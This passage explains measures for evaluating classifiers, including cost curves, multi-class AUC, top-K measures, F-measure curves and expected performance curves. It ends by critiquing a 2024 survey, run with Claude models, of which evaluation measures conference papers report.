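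If the three classes are equally common, both classifiers are at (0.05, 0.90) on all three graphs. But if labelling a flu patient as healthy costs 10 and every other error costs 1, the first classifier has an expected cost of 0.10 per patient and the second has 0.40. The points also move when the class mix changes. If healthy people outnumber cold patients by nine to one, the first classifier's FP for flu rises to 0.09 and the second's falls to 0.01.

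Fawcett describes two ways to extend the AUC to several classes. Provost and Domingos average the AUCs of the one-against-the-rest ROC curves, weighted by class frequency, so the result depends on the class frequencies. Hand and Till take the unweighted average of the AUCs for all pairs of classes, which does not depend on the class frequencies but is hard to show on a graph.

A cost graph is still possible if only one cost is very uncertain. With the priors and the other costs fixed, each classifier's expected cost is a straight line when plotted against the uncertain cost. As the cost of labelling a flu patient as healthy rises from 1 to 10, the first classifier's expected cost stays at 0.10, while the second's rises from 0.10 to 0.40.

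### Decisions that share a budget

As in the dispute over the AUC, the right measure depends on whether users decide on each case separately or have a limited number of places to fill, such as the accounts a team has time to check. Flores and colleagues recommend measures for both situations:

| | Separate decisions | Limited number of places, K |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or K known | Net benefit | Precision or recall among the K highest scores |
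| Threshold or K uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |

Recall is another name for TP. They place accuracy with net benefit, as the special case in which both errors cost the same.

When K is fixed, the cost ratio drops out of the comparison. Suppose that h of the K chosen cases are positive, out of P positives among N cases. Precision is h/K, recall is h/P, and net benefit is

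[h − (K − h)·t/(1 − t)] / N,

where t is the threshold probability. All three rise with h, so they rank classifiers in the same order whatever t is. The hull also remains sufficient for a fixed workload if the team is willing to mix classifiers.

Costs still matter for deciding how many accounts the team should be able to check. Suppose A, B and C are three thresholds on one score, and there are 100 defrauded and 500 legitimate accounts. If the team can check 75 accounts, it checks those that A flags. Of the next 105 accounts by score, 29% are fraudulent. If a miss costs as much as 25 false alarms, checking one more account saves an average of 6.4 times the cost of a false alarm. The manager can compare that saving with the cost of another analyst.

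There can also be more places than cases worth choosing. Flores and colleagues note that top-K measures make sense only if more than K cases would benefit from being chosen. If a miss costs only twice as much as a false alarm, filling 180 places costs the equivalent of 140 false alarms, while stopping after 75 costs 125. Recall among the top 180 wouldn't show that stopping earlier costs less.

The AUC covers every possible number of places, so a team that always has between 50 and 150 would do better to average recall over that range.

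### Aims other than minimum cost

People who search documents or images often want a high F score, also called the F-measure, which is the weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. Write λ for the number of negatives per positive and α for the weight on precision. The F-measure is then

F = TP / (α·(TP + λ·FP) + 1 − α).

F1 is the version with α = 1/2. Because TP is also in the denominator, F isn't a weighted sum of the error rates, so plotting F against the class prior gives a curve for a fixed classifier instead of a straight line. Soleymani, Granger and Fumera propose this plot in *F-Measure Curves* as the counterpart of cost curves. A scoring classifier has one curve per threshold, and its overall performance is the upper envelope of these curves, since higher values are better.

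These are the F1 values for the running example:

| | Half positive | One sixth positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Always positive | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

By F1, A is best when fewer than a sixth of the cases are positive, and B is best from there up to 58%. Flagging nothing always has an F1 of 0, so A looks useful even when only 1% of cases are positive. But on the cost graph with equal error costs, flagging nothing is much better than A at that prior.

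The convex hull still identifies every classifier that can have the highest F. Rearranging the formula for a fixed value of F gives

TP = [α·λ·F·FP + (1 − α)·F] / (1 − α·F),

which is a straight line in ROC space. The best point is therefore always a corner of the hull, and D never has the highest F1.

The slope of this line depends on F, which makes F1 hard to interpret as a cost. Setting the slope equal to that of an iso-performance line shows that choosing the threshold with the highest F1 is equivalent to minimising cost when a miss costs 2/F − 1 times as much as a false alarm, where F is that highest F1. A miss therefore counts as 1.5 false alarms if the best F1 is 0.80, and as 19 if it is 0.10. The implied costs depend on how good the classifier is, and Hand objects to the AUC on the same grounds.

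Soleymani and colleagues prefer their graph for imbalanced data because F responds more strongly to the class mix. One classifier in their example has a TP of 0.88 and an FP of 0.04. When negatives go from three to four per positive, its precision falls from 0.88 to 0.85, while its expected cost with equal error costs improves from 0.060 to 0.056. The classifier has a higher error rate on positives than on negatives, so its overall error rate falls when positives are rarer, but a larger share of its alarms are false. Which measure to use depends on whether the user cares more about total errors or the share of alarms that are false. The F values printed for this example are wrong. They include an F of 1 for this classifier at three negatives per positive, when the formula gives 0.88.

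Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed expected performance curves for a different problem, which they met in identity verification systems. An ROC curve drawn on test data shows error rates at thresholds that a user might never have chosen in advance. To draw an expected performance curve, one chooses the best threshold for each of a series of weights on the two kinds of error, using separate development data, and plots that threshold's performance on the test data. The measure can be the error rate, the F-measure or anything else computed from the test results.

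In the earlier example, recalibrated scores put the switch from B to C at a cost ratio of 17 instead of 10, so a manager for whom a miss costs as much as 14 false alarms would use B. At that ratio, an expected performance curve of cost would show B's 0.633, while the lower envelope would show C's 0.533. The expected performance curve therefore includes the loss from choosing a threshold imperfectly, but its values depend on the size of the development set as well as on the model.

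### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed conference papers from 2024, using the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to list the measures in each paper. Their results give some idea of how often researchers use measures suited to uncertain conditions. Among papers with binary classifiers, accuracy appeared in about 56% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At the health conference CHIL, 79% reported the AUC and 34% reported accuracy. The area under the precision-recall curve appeared in 28% of the CHIL papers, compared with 9% at ICML and 3% at FAccT.

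Flores and colleagues conclude that most researchers use measures that don't match their problems, because most decisions are separate and have uncertain thresholds. The evidence that most decisions are of this kind is limited. The researchers had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reread the papers that Haiku had identified, and its results suggested that separate decisions were overwhelmingly common. But they left this finding out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

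The figures for accuracy and the AUC are more reliable. A person checked only "a handful" of papers but found that the model had reported these two measures well. It was sometimes unclear whether a paper used precision and recall as measures in their own right or mentioned them only in connection with the precision-recall curve. Sonnet reread only the papers Haiku had selected, so it could not recover any Haiku had missed.

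The low figures for proper scores need more caution. The instructions to Haiku mentioned the Brier score, but the list of permitted names for its final answer did not, so a paper that used it might have been counted under mean squared error or not at all. Cross-entropy was on the list, but many papers mention it only as the training loss. The paper also puts the Brier score below 15% and log loss below 5% in one place, but in another it puts proper scores together below 15% overall and below 5% at ICML.

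The survey covers one year of conference papers, and researchers who report accuracy on a benchmark may use other measures when they deploy a model. The instructions included ROC, precision-recall, Brier and decision curves but not cost curves, so the survey gives no estimate of how many researchers use cost curves.
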